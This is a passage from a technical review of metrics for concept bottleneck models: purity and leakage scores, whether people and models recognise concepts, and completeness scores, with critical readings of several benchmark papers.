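The OIS also missed much of the code. In this test any two true concepts agree about 58 per cent of the time, so the off-diagonal entries of the oracle matrix are about 0.58. A network that decoded the scores perfectly would raise all 20 entries to 1, giving an OIS of about 0.75, more than three times the measured value. A low OIS therefore shows only that a small network extracted little extra information. On another dataset, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the OIS hardly changed once the networks had at least 32 hidden units, but those scores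 contained no deliberately hidden code.

### Background colour and interventions

The same researchers tested trained models on dSprites, a collection of simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. The five concepts were yes-or-no versions of shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. They were independent of one another and fully determined which of eight classes a picture belonged to.

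In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75 per cent of the training pictures a background shade that depended on the class. A CBM trained on these pictures had higher task accuracy in validation than an identical CBM trained on the originals, with similar concept accuracy. On test pictures without the added shades, both models still predicted the concepts well, but the first predicted the class poorly, even though the concepts determine the class. The researchers infer that its concept scores had also encoded the background. Its OIS and NIS were both significantly higher than the other model's.

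A purity matrix has no column for background shade. It can register this cue only indirectly, and only because the shade depended on the class, which depended on the other concepts. If a score encodes something unrelated to every concept on the list, neither the OIS nor the NIS will show it.

Impure scores can also cause interventions to make predictions worse. If the score for shape contains information about size, correcting the shape overwrites size information that the label predictor was using. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a CBM that passed on probabilities with one that passed on logits. The two had fairly similar concept and task accuracy, but correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the probability model's predictions and made the logit model's considerably worse. The logit model also had the higher OIS and NIS.

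The difference might have arisen because correcting logits requires a stand-in value for "true". The researchers therefore compared two logit models that differed only in the size of their label predictors. Corrections helped the model with the larger label predictor and harmed the other, which had the higher OIS and NIS. This supports their explanation, although two pairs of models are too few to establish how reliably either score predicts the effect of an intervention.

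In another experiment, they made the concept predictor smaller, and the OIS rose. They conclude that small networks are forced to mix concepts. But concept accuracy also fell, so some of the rise may reflect ordinary errors.

They also compared models trained with and without concept labels. CBMs that passed on probabilities had the purest scores. Concept whitening was no purer than methods trained without concept labels, even though it uses such labels and explicitly removes correlations between its concept axes.

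### The interconcept leakage score

Parisini and colleagues object that the OIS is both biased and noisy, and propose a replacement based on mutual information. Their interconcept leakage score compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do. With *ĉ* for a score and *c* for a true value, the formula for concepts 1 and 2 is:

leakage = max(0, I(*ĉ*₁;*ĉ*₂)/√(H(*ĉ*₁)H(*ĉ*₂)) − I(*c*₁;*c*₂)/√(H(*c*₁)H(*c*₂)))

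Dividing by the entropies keeps each term between 0 and 1. The score for a whole model is the average over all pairs of concepts. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, so missing information no longer counts as impurity. The clean but inaccurate model with an OIS of 0.28 would have an interconcept leakage of 0 if its two scores were independent.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, two CBMs trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The interconcept leakage score, together with a companion score for leaked information about the label, correctly identified the worse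 model in each pair. The OIS varied so much across retrainings of its small networks that the differences were not statistically significant.

The NIS did worse. It appeared to fall as leakage rose, the opposite of what the interventions indicated, and it was high for every model examined.

They also trained dozens of CBMs on each of several datasets and correlated each measure with the accuracy lost in such interventions. A good measure of impurity should have a high positive correlation with that loss. TabularToy is a synthetic dataset of numbers, and each of the two image datasets has one version with independent concepts and one with correlated concepts.

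| Dataset | Interconcept leakage | OIS |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak correlations | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strong correlations | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, independent | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues write that their scores systematically outperform the OIS. For interconcept leakage, they do so on five of the eight datasets, and the OIS does slightly better on the other three. Their advantage is clearest on the two collections of real photographs, where the OIS performed poorly.

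They also object that the OIS is well above zero for hard CBMs, while interconcept leakage is close to zero. They regard hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction, because the concept predictor never learns from the labels and rounding removes the decimals. But the OIS also counts ordinary errors, which hard CBMs make too. Hard scores can also be impure. If a hard score for "grey tail" copied the colour of the wings, it would reveal more about the wings than the true colour of the tail does. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes leakage as a problem for both soft and hard concepts.

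The interconcept leakage score can be high even when neither concept's score contains information about the other concept, because it compares the two scores with each other. Suppose half of a set of photographs are blurred, and a model gives both of two independent concepts a score of 0.5 on those and the correct 0 or 1 on the rest. If each concept is present half the time, each score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the two share 1 bit of mutual information. The leakage is 1/1.5 = 0.67, but the shared information is only about whether the photograph is blurred.

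Parisini and colleagues used a related measure for concept embedding models, which give the label predictor a vector for each concept. When they put more weight on the concepts in training, each vector became more informative about its own concept and also about the others. They found no setting that made the vectors more informative about their own concepts without this side effect.

### How CBM-Bench measures purity

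CBM-Bench, the set of tests by Alshami and colleagues, compares a wider range of models, six of which learn from concept labels. Three of the six pass hard concepts to the label predictor: an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together. The other three are soft: the original CBM, a concept embedding model and a "minimal" CBM that adds noise to its concept layer during training. Alshami and colleagues trained each model three times on each of three datasets.

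| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 11,788 | 200 | 112 |
| PartImageNet (animals and objects) | 24,067 | 158 | 40 |
| Pascal-Part (animals and objects) | 4,737 | 20 | 89 |

They chose these datasets because all three have both concept labels and outlines of the relevant parts or objects. This let them use the same models to measure purity, leakage, output completeness and whether a concept responds to the right part of the image.

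Their purity score starts from the variation of information, which is the uncertainty that remains about a true concept once the score is known plus the uncertainty that remains about the score once the true concept is known:

VI = H(true concept | score) + H(score | true concept)

They convert this distance into an agreement score, 1/(1 + VI), which is 1 for a perfect match. The model's purity is the gap between a true concept's best and second-best agreement scores, averaged over all true concepts.

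The highest possible purity depends on the data. If two independent concepts are each present in half the images and have perfect hard scores, each concept has an agreement of 1 with its own score. Its VI with the other concept's score is 2 bits and the agreement is 1/3, so the purity is 0.67. If the concepts are instead both present or both absent in 90 per cent of images, equally perfect scores have a purity of only 0.48. The measure therefore penalises scores for reflecting a real correlation, which is the problem that the oracle matrix was meant to solve.

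Rare concepts lower the maximum purity too. If two independent concepts are each present in 10 per cent of images, which is about the average rate in the bird data, perfect scores again have a purity of 0.48. Purity also doesn't measure whether scores have the right names. If a model used its "black" score for fur and its "furry" score for blackness, its purity would stay the same, because each true concept would still have one clear match.

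Hard CBMs had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the hard models' predictions correspond more distinctly to individual concepts, which agrees with their finding that these models leaked almost no information about the label.

However, some of the difference may come from the formula. If a soft score's decimals are random noise, spread evenly over 16 levels near 0 and 16 levels near 1, the noise adds 4 bits to every VI. With two independent, evenly split concepts, agreement with the right score falls from 1 to 1/5, and agreement with the wrong one falls from 1/3 to 1/7. Purity drops from 0.67 to 0.06, although the noise carries no information about any concept. Unless the researchers round soft scores before they calculate purity, the measure favours hard models for reasons unrelated to how much information their scores carry about the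 concepts.

All models were less pure on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on the birds, which Alshami and colleagues attribute to the datasets. One likely reason is that the concepts often appear together. PartImageNet's training set has 6,059 images showing a quadruped's head and 5,784 showing a quadruped's body, presumably mostly the same images. Even a perfect model would be unlikely to score well on such a pair. Giving the concepts more weight in training raised purity slightly, and every model was purest at the highest weight tested.

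#### Purity inside the network

A score can also be accurate while the parts of the network that produce it respond to a mixture of concepts. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) studied the filters of an image network, units that each respond to a particular visual pattern, and put those with similar activity together to form 16 groups. They measured group coherence, which is high if the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept, and concept coverage, which is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept belong to one group. Their overall score is the square root of the product of the two.

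On the bird data, a concept embedding model had slightly higher concept accuracy than an ordinary CBM (91.5 against 90.8 per cent) but a lower overall score (0.362 against 0.500). Its filter groups were more coherent, but each concept's filters were scattered over more groups. Huang and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Their measure also relies on correlations between filters and concepts, so a filter for grey wings will seem to respond to grey tails as well.

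### What can be measured without concept labels

Researchers can still calculate an OIS for a model that discovers its concepts without labels, as long as they have a labelled test set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do this by pairing each true concept with the discovered concept that predicts it best, starting with the strongest match. Without any labels, researchers can't compare a concept's scores with the truth, so they can only check whether it responds to one kind of thing (monosemantic) or several (polysemantic).

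Monosemanticity is a weaker property than purity. A discovered concept that responds only to birds' tails is monosemantic, but it is not pure if the decimals of its score also reveal the species.

Alshami and colleagues applied two measures of polysemanticity to five models that discover their own concepts. Both measures start with the 15 images in which a concept scores highest and locate the region of each image that contributed most to the score. Concept Polysemantic Entropy, which comes from earlier work, uses a vision-language model to describe each region in a few words and merges similar descriptions. It then calculates the entropy of the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1, which is low if most regions get the same description.

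Their own measure, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, uses no words. DINOv2, an image model trained without text, turns each region into a vector, and a clustering method sorts the vectors into two to six groups. The silhouette score measures how much closer the vectors are to their own group than to the nearest other group. If the best grouping's silhouette score exceeds a chosen threshold, the concept counts as polysemantic. The evaluated model's score is the share of its concepts that are polysemantic.

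The two measures gave conflicting results for the two models that use a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together. These models were among the most polysemantic by the entropy measure, but the least polysemantic by the visual measure at low thresholds. Alshami and colleagues favor the visual measure, whose results fit earlier user studies of these models. They argue that words are too coarse for some visual patterns and that cutting regions out of images introduces errors.

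A vision-language model might describe the same striped texture as a zebra, a shirt and a fence. The entropy would be high because the objects differ, but the visual vectors could still be close together. The two measures would then give different results, and whether the concept is polysemantic depends on whether "one kind of thing" means one object or one appearance.

Alshami and colleagues also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. The correlation with these judgements was 0.51 for the visual measure and 0.18 for the entropy measure. The reported p-values are 0.023 and 0.002 respectively, but the weaker correlation cannot have the lower p-value if both come from the same 60 concepts. The visual measure had the higher correlation, but this inconsistency makes its advantage less certain.

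The visual measure can also mistake a concept with unrelated regions for a monosemantic one. It counts a concept as polysemantic only if its regions form distinct groups, and fifteen regions with nothing in common would form no clear groups. Semantic coherence, the average similarity between the regions, can reveal this error. In a test on photographs of everyday scenes, 38 per cent of the concepts in the model D-CBM were visually polysemantic, against 39 per cent in MSAE, one of the Matryoshka models. But coherence was 0.194 for D-CBM and 0.349 for MSAE, so the regions behind D-CBM's concepts had much less in common.

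For models with a sparse autoencoder, CBM-Bench also measures disentanglement, which it defines as how different the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary are from one another. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between directions, with negative similarities counted as zero. All three models with such a dictionary scored highly, but a high score doesn't rule out duplicates. A dictionary of 6,144 directions that contained every direction twice but was otherwise perfectly separated would still score 0.9998. Alshami and colleagues describe the measure as a check for redundancy that doesn't show whether the concepts mean anything.

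## Precision: can people and the model recognise the concept?

Shang and colleagues call a concept precise if both people and the model can recognise it clearly. This definition combines three questions that need separate tests: whether people agree on when the concept applies, whether the model detects it correctly, and whether the model uses the right evidence to detect it. Suppose a model correctly labels a bird's tail as grey, but only because it has recognised a species whose tails were always grey in the training data. People agree about the tail and the model's label is correct, but the model would give the same label if the tail were painted red.

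### Accuracy, recall and statistical precision

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images contain a concept. A detector flags 30 images, and 15 of those contain it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 15 | 5 |
| Concept absent | 15 | 965 |

Statistical precision, the share of flagged images that contain the concept, is 15/30 = 0.5. Recall, the share of images with the concept that the detector flags, is 15/20 = 0.75. Concept accuracy is (15 + 965)/1,000 = 98 per cent. A detector that never flagged an image would also have an accuracy of 98 per cent, but its recall would be 0.

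Statistical precision depends on how common the concept is. If half the images contained the concept, and the detector still found 75 per cent of those and raised a false alarm on 15 in every 980 of the others, its statistical precision would be 0.98.

All of these figures compare the detector with one set of labels. They don't show whether another person would have given the same labels, or which part of the image the detector relied on.

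### Do people agree on when the concept applies?

People can understand a word and still disagree about when to use it. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test concept-based models, includes the concepts "attractive", "big nose" and "oval face". One annotator may label a nose as big when another would not.

The bird data's labels for body parts and colours are also inconsistent, although these concepts seem more objective. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of the 112 bird concepts. They checked whether annotators had marked a concept in photographs of species that have it according to the majority vote. The annotators had done so only 57.5 per cent of the time. Counting absent concepts as well raises agreement between the annotators and the majority vote to 79.4 per cent, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Some mismatches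 occur because the photographs differ, for example when a branch hides the tail, so not all of them reflect disagreement between people.

People did much better on images that Bader and colleagues generated for their own test, each showing a bird with one altered attribute. Volunteers chose, for example, the bird's crown colour, and 94.0 per cent of their answers matched the intended one. But the researchers had already discarded attributes that human checkers found unclear in more than a tenth of the images, so the result applies to concepts selected for being easy to recognise.

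#### How many concepts people can handle

People may agree on single concepts but still struggle to follow an explanation made of many. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups received 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each one as present or absent. A fourth group received example images of each class instead. All participants then tried to work out which of four classes a model had predicted.

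| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' own marks gave the highest score to the right class. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the true concepts did so, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. Mistakes in recognition lowered the participants' score by about 35 percentage points. The concepts helped them barely more than a few example images would have.

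The recognition figures measure only recall, so they don't account for concepts that participants wrongly marked as present. They also varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 percentage points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The number comes mainly from a separate question, in which participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's prediction and chose the length they preferred. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Recognition had already dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts, and the researchers did not test it at 64, so the results do not show a threshold at 32. The recommendation also concerns how many concepts a person sees at once, so a model with a bank of 500 could meet this limit by displaying the eight that contributed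 most to a prediction.

#### Concepts without a given name

When a model discovers its own concepts, they have no names for people to check against an image. Researchers instead show people the images that activate a concept most strongly and test whether they can see what the images have in common. In a study described in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people were shown sets of five images and looked for the one that didn't belong to a concept. They also named concepts in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". The two tasks can give different results, since someone may spot the odd image but be unable to say what the others share.

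*ConEx* (2026) asked 58 participants to describe each concept they found recognisable, and measured agreement by calculating how similar the descriptions were. Ideally, people describe the same concept in similar words and different concepts in different words. If everyone wrote "striped fur" for two separate concepts, agreement would be perfect but the concepts would be indistinguishable. Participants who couldn't recognise a concept gave no description, so the agreement score is only meaningful together with the share of concepts that people recognised.

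Recognition may also depend on how the images are displayed. *FaCT* (2025) tested the same 200 concepts with and without the relevant evidence highlighted, and none of its 38 respondents saw both versions of a concept. Alshami and colleagues showed only highlighted regions when they asked 45 people how many different things each discovered concept responded to. Agreement between the participants was 0.698, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so they mostly agreed but still differed on a fair number of concepts.

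### Does the model detect the concept correctly?

Some phrases clearly fail this test, even without measurement. Concept banks that language models wrote for the bird photographs include "loud, rasping voice" and "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses". Both are easy to understand, but neither describes anything visible in a photograph, so a model's score for them must reflect something else.

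Visible concepts can be difficult too. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many common concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they explain, which breaks Shang and colleagues' rule of thumb. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of an existing image network, then compared the results with how well networks recognised the classes. They measured both with normalised average precision, which treats all concepts and classes as equally common.

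The median score was 7.6 per cent for concepts in everyday scenes and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. In the bird data, it was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while the five most important concepts in its explanation ranged from 9.6 per cent for "screen door" to 39.9 per cent for "toilet". The model recognises the room more reliably than its contents, so an explanation that derives "bathroom" from these concepts is unlikely to describe how the model reached its answer.

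The values are low partly because of the scale. For the birds, it assumes that each concept appears in one image in 200, and the detector in the worked example would have a statistical precision of only 0.20 at that frequency. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network had learned to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of features that had already been learned. Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained similar results with features from a network trained on scenes, but that network had also learned to recognise classes rather than objects.

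#### Vision-language models as annotators

Many CBMs now learn their concepts from a vision-language model's labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (*Machine Learning*, 2026), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues compared such labels with existing annotations on three datasets: Shapes3d, which consists of computer-generated scenes and has 42 concepts such as "red wall" and "blue floor"; CelebA, with 39 concepts; and the bird data, with 112.

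They tested CLIP, Grounding DINO (which locates objects that match a phrase) and LLaVA (which answers questions about images). The table gives statistical precision, then recall, each averaged over concepts.

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

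CLIP produces similarity scores, which Debole and colleagues converted to yes-or-no answers using a threshold for each concept. They fitted these thresholds to true labels from part of the test set, so CLIP's results benefit from labels that would not be available in practice.

The paper calls the reference labels expert annotations, but the bird labels came from crowdworkers. In Shapes3d the true values are the settings of the program that drew the scenes, so the poor results there can't be due to faulty labels. They can hardly be due to difficult words either, because "red" and "wall" must have appeared many times in the training data of all three annotators. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the training images. If so, a concept can be precise for photographs but not for computer graphics, and testing it on one kind of image doesn't establish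 its precision on another.

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on these labels. On Shapes3d, where the task is to find a red pill-shaped object, Lf-CBM reached an F1 score (a combined measure of statistical precision and recall) of 0.96 for the label, compared with 0.99 for a CBM trained on the true concepts. But the average AUC for the concepts was 0.31 for Lf-CBM and 0.99 for the other model, so Lf-CBM predicted the label well despite very poor concepts.

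The concept figures are puzzling because an AUC of 0.31 is normally worse than guessing, which scores 0.5, and many of the paper's other values are also well below 0.5. They would make sense as areas under a curve of statistical precision against recall, where guessing scores only the concept's frequency, which averages 0.12 in Shapes3d. The figures are safer to use for ranking models than as absolute values.

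According to the paper's abstract, concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated". Its results only partly support this. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, which measures whether each score depends on one true concept. Its correlation with the Oracle Impurity Score, where lower is better, was −0.76, so more accurate concepts were generally purer by this measure too. Only leakage was largely unrelated to the other measures of concept quality. The claim holds better for task accuracy, because models often predicted the label well from poor concepts. The 75 models are five repetitions of 15 combinations of method and dataset, so they provide less evidence than 75 independent models would.

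### Does the model use the right evidence?

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman et al., 2021) was among the first papers to examine which parts of an image CBMs use. It used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three mapping methods tested highlighted the leg. This was true of both jointly and independently trained models. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but also suspected that the maps might be unsuitable for this kind of model.

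#### Grounding scores

Alshami and colleagues quantified this kind of inspection with a grounding score, the share of the map's positive values that fall inside an outline drawn by annotators. If 30 per cent of the positive values for "quadruped tail" lie on the tail, the score is 0.30. The table gives the range of scores across six supervised CBMs for three ways of drawing the map.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
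|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

On the bird data, the choice of attribution method affects the score more than the choice of model does, and it can reverse the models' ranking. The minimal CBM has the lowest score with Grad-CAM but ties for the highest with input × gradient. The rank correlation between those two methods is −0.03 on the birds and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. These scores therefore can't show which model is best grounded, and they support Margeloiu and colleagues' doubts about the maps.

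The general level is more informative once we account for the size of the outlines. A map spread evenly over the whole image would score the share of the image that the outline covers. In Pascal-Part's training images, this share averages 5.4 per cent over the 89 concepts, so the models did little better than an even spread. In PartImageNet the average is 7.3 per cent, and the models scored between one and a half and just over three times that. The outlines in the bird data surround the whole bird, so a high score there shows that the model used the bird and not the background, but not that it used the wing to predict concepts about the wing.

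#### Changing the image outside the concept

Instead of using saliency maps, researchers can change the image and observe the concept score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept. For "grey tail", this is the tail, so the score should change when researchers cover the tail but not when they cover the beak.

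On the bird data, blacking out the relevant part changed a CBM's scores by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. In one bird photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered, presumably from the head and body. Both changes are small partly because the averages include absent concepts, whose scores had little room to fall, but a model that relied on the right parts should still show a clearer difference between the two.

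Raman and colleagues show mathematically why a model can predict a concept accurately without detecting the concept itself. Suppose the model can already identify *s* other concepts. Each applies in at least a share β of images and, when it does, predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. The model's error is then at most α + (1 − β)^*s*. With five such concepts, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, this is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The second term is the chance that none of the five applies, provided they are independent. Birds' features are not independent, so the bound illustrates the mechanism better than it predicts actual error rates.

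A more demanding test allows any change outside the local region, including pixel patterns designed to mislead the model. Raman and colleagues used drawings in which each position held either a triangle or a square, independently of the others. A seven-layer CBM identified every shape correctly and passed the masking test: its scores changed by an average of 0.500 when the relevant position was masked and 0.052 when others were. But patterns designed to mislead it, placed elsewhere in the picture, could move its scores by 1.000, the whole range. Deeper networks were more vulnerable, even with the same number of parameters. The test shows that a model can depend on irrelevant pixels even when the shapes in its training data are independent of each other, though such patterns may never occur in practice.

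The third test measures how much a concept's score varies between images that have the same true value for that concept. The scores varied less when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. The bird data is particularly limited in this respect, because its concepts are labelled by species, which allows at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts, however many photographs there are.

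#### Swapping one attribute

Bader and colleagues tested combinations of attributes that never occur in a given bird species. Their benchmark, SUB, contains 38,400 generated images of 33 species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one like this. To prevent this, the researchers generated a second bird that naturally had the attribute and tied the two images together early in the process, so that the first took on the new feature. They then removed failures with the help of a vision-language model and human checkers.

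A model that relies on the crown should predict "yellow crown" and stop predicting "blue crown". Alshami and colleagues applied the test to their six CBMs. The last row gives the results for Bader and colleagues' volunteers, who labelled only the generated images.

| Model | Concept accuracy on ordinary bird photographs | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the removed one |
|---|---|---|---|
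| Original CBM | 95% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 96% | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 96% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 96% | 30.7% | 48.9% |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | 96% | 33.9% | 47.9% |
| Minimal CBM | 72% | 32.9% | 41.1% |
| Volunteers | not tested | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Both papers stress that the models detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This is weak evidence, because a model that rarely reports any concept will fall below 50 per cent whatever it has learned. One CBM with a separate network for each concept, in Bader and colleagues' experiments, reported the new attribute in 0.4 per cent of images and the removed one in none. The comparison between the last two columns is stronger evidence. All six models reported the removed attribute more often than the new one, as they would if they identified the species and then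 reported its usual concepts.

How a model is trained may matter more than its design. Bader and colleagues' own concept embedding model predicted the new attribute in 45.7 per cent of images and the removed one in 12.8 per cent, but its concept accuracy on ordinary photographs was just 81.3 per cent. They also trained CBMs on the original labels for each photograph instead of the majority vote for the species. With this change, an independently trained CBM predicted the removed attribute less often (26.4 per cent, down from 48.4), but it also predicted the new one less often (32.8 per cent, down from 40.8).

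CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute, or none, from each group, such as crown colour. The best of them chose the new attribute in 46.8 per cent of images, compared with 9.3 per cent expected from guessing. But the models chose the removed attribute two to three times as often as expected from guessing, so large-scale training reduces the problem but does not solve it.

### Terms that only specialists know

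"Osteophyte" is the medical term for a bone spur. Radiologists know what it means, but most patients don't, and the term may be too rare in CLIP's training data for the model to connect it with anything in an X-ray. Whether the concept is precise therefore depends on who reads the explanation and which model produces the score.

Whether a concept's name affects the model's scores depends on how the model learned the concept. The knee CBM learned from X-rays that radiologists had labelled, so its scores would be the same whether the concept was named "osteophyte", "bone spur" or "concept 4". CLIP compares the image with the phrase itself, so a different name gives different scores. Developers could test "osteophyte" and "bone spur" on a few hundred labelled X-rays, use the phrase that detects the finding better, and show readers the one they understand.

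Translating a technical term into plain words works only if a plain equivalent exists. The bird concepts include "buff nape", where buff is a pale yellowish brown and the nape is the back of the neck. Translating it as "brown neck" would confuse it with "brown nape", a separate concept on the same list. A definition or a few example photographs would keep the distinction for human readers. CLIP's average results on the bird data, a statistical precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58, don't show whether it can distinguish buff from brown.

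Shang and colleagues' rule of thumb allows more expert terms than their examples suggest, because it judges each concept relative to the class it explains. It rules out "amphibian" as an explanation of "frog" but allows "osteophyte" as an explanation of an arthritis grade, since anyone who can interpret the grade probably knows what an osteophyte is. A patient who reads the same explanation may not understand either the term or the grade.

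Results from one group of readers may not carry over to another. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants were online workers, and the paper's example explanation for "bedroom" includes "sconce" and "ottoman". An interior designer would probably recognise more of those concepts, just as a radiologist would recognise more osteophytes. A recall of 57 or 72 per cent applies to the words and readers tested, so a hospital would have to test its own concepts on its own staff to find out whether its explanations were precise.

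## Completeness: what it means for concepts to be enough

A concept set is complete if its concepts hold enough information for a given goal, which can be to predict the task label or to reproduce the outputs of a particular model. A set can be complete for either goal without being complete for the other.

### Complete for a task and complete for a model

A concept set is complete for a task if the input reveals nothing more about the label once the true value of every concept is known. Written with conditional entropy, the condition is:

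H(*Y*|*C*) = H(*Y*|*C*,*X*)

Here *Y* is the label, *C* stands for all the true concept values and *X* is the input. A set of concepts can be complete without determining the label. In the earlier example of eight knees, the four with slight joint narrowing were evenly split between mild and severe. Narrowing alone is a complete set if a radiologist who saw the whole X-ray would be equally unsure about those four, but it is incomplete if a bone spur on the X-ray would let the radiologist tell mild from severe.

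A concept set is complete for a model if the concept values alone are enough to work out the model's output for any input. The true label doesn't matter, because the model may be wrong.

Suppose that bone spurs and joint narrowing fully determine how severe knee arthritis is. One network also gives higher grades to X-rays from an older machine, because the hospital that owns it treats sicker patients. The two concepts are complete for the task but not for this network, which can give different grades to two knees with the same spurs and narrowing. Another network grades by spurs alone, so the single concept "bone spur" is complete for that network but not for the task.

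In a CBM, the label predictor receives only the concept scores, so the scores are always complete for the model's own outputs. Kůr and colleagues therefore assign such models a completeness error of zero. The concepts may still be incomplete for the task. Measuring task completeness with the model's scores can give a different result from measuring it with the true concept values, because the scores may contain leaked information.

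### The completeness score

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure of how completely a set of concepts explains a trained network. They split the network at one layer into lower layers, which turn an input into activations, and upper layers, which turn the activations into a prediction. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its score for an input is the dot product of that direction and the input's activations. They set products below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the input is not close to the concept.

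Image networks have separate activations for many overlapping patches of the image, and each patch gets its own concept scores. One layer of VGG-16, a widely used image network, has 49 patches, so ten concepts produce 490 scores. These scores record where in the image each concept appears and how strongly.

To measure how much information the scores hold, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn them back into activations. They feed the result into the original upper layers, which they leave unchanged, and check how often the prediction is right. The completeness score is:

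completeness = (*A*_concepts − *A*_chance) / (*A*_model − *A*_chance)

- *A*_concepts is the best accuracy that any mapping from the concept scores to activations can achieve. In practice, the small network's accuracy serves as an estimate.
- *A*_model is the accuracy of the original network.
- *A*_chance is the accuracy of guessing. Subtracting it ensures that useless concepts score 0.

Suppose a network recognises ten equally common classes with 90 per cent accuracy, and the best prediction from the concept scores is 70 per cent accurate. Chance accuracy is 10 per cent, so the completeness score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. When classes differ in frequency, *A*_chance must be the accuracy of the best guess without any concepts. If 90 per cent of X-rays are healthy, always answering "healthy" is right 90 per cent of the time, so setting *A*_chance to 0.5 would give an empty concept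 set a score well above 0.

Keeping the original upper layers ties the score to the network the concepts are supposed to explain. It also saves computation, because only the small network needs training. However, both accuracies measure agreement with the true labels, not with the network's predictions. If the original network and its reconstruction from concepts are each right on 90 per cent of images but make their mistakes on different ones, the completeness score is 1 even though the two disagree on 20 per cent of images.

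The same formula can measure completeness for a task. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) do this by removing the network from the calculation and using the true labels instead of its predictions, so *A*_model is 1.

The PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a tutorial for a software library, instead divides the performance of a CBM by that of a black-box baseline, which here receives the true concept values as well as the image. In its example, a CBM decides whether a car may cross a junction, using concepts such as "green light on selected lane" and "ambulance seen". The CBM's AUC is 0.9467 and the baseline's is 0.9758, so the completeness is 97.01 per cent. Subtracting 0.5 from both AUCs to correct for guessing would reduce this to 93.9 per cent. Without that correction, a CBM that only guessed would still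 score 51 per cent.

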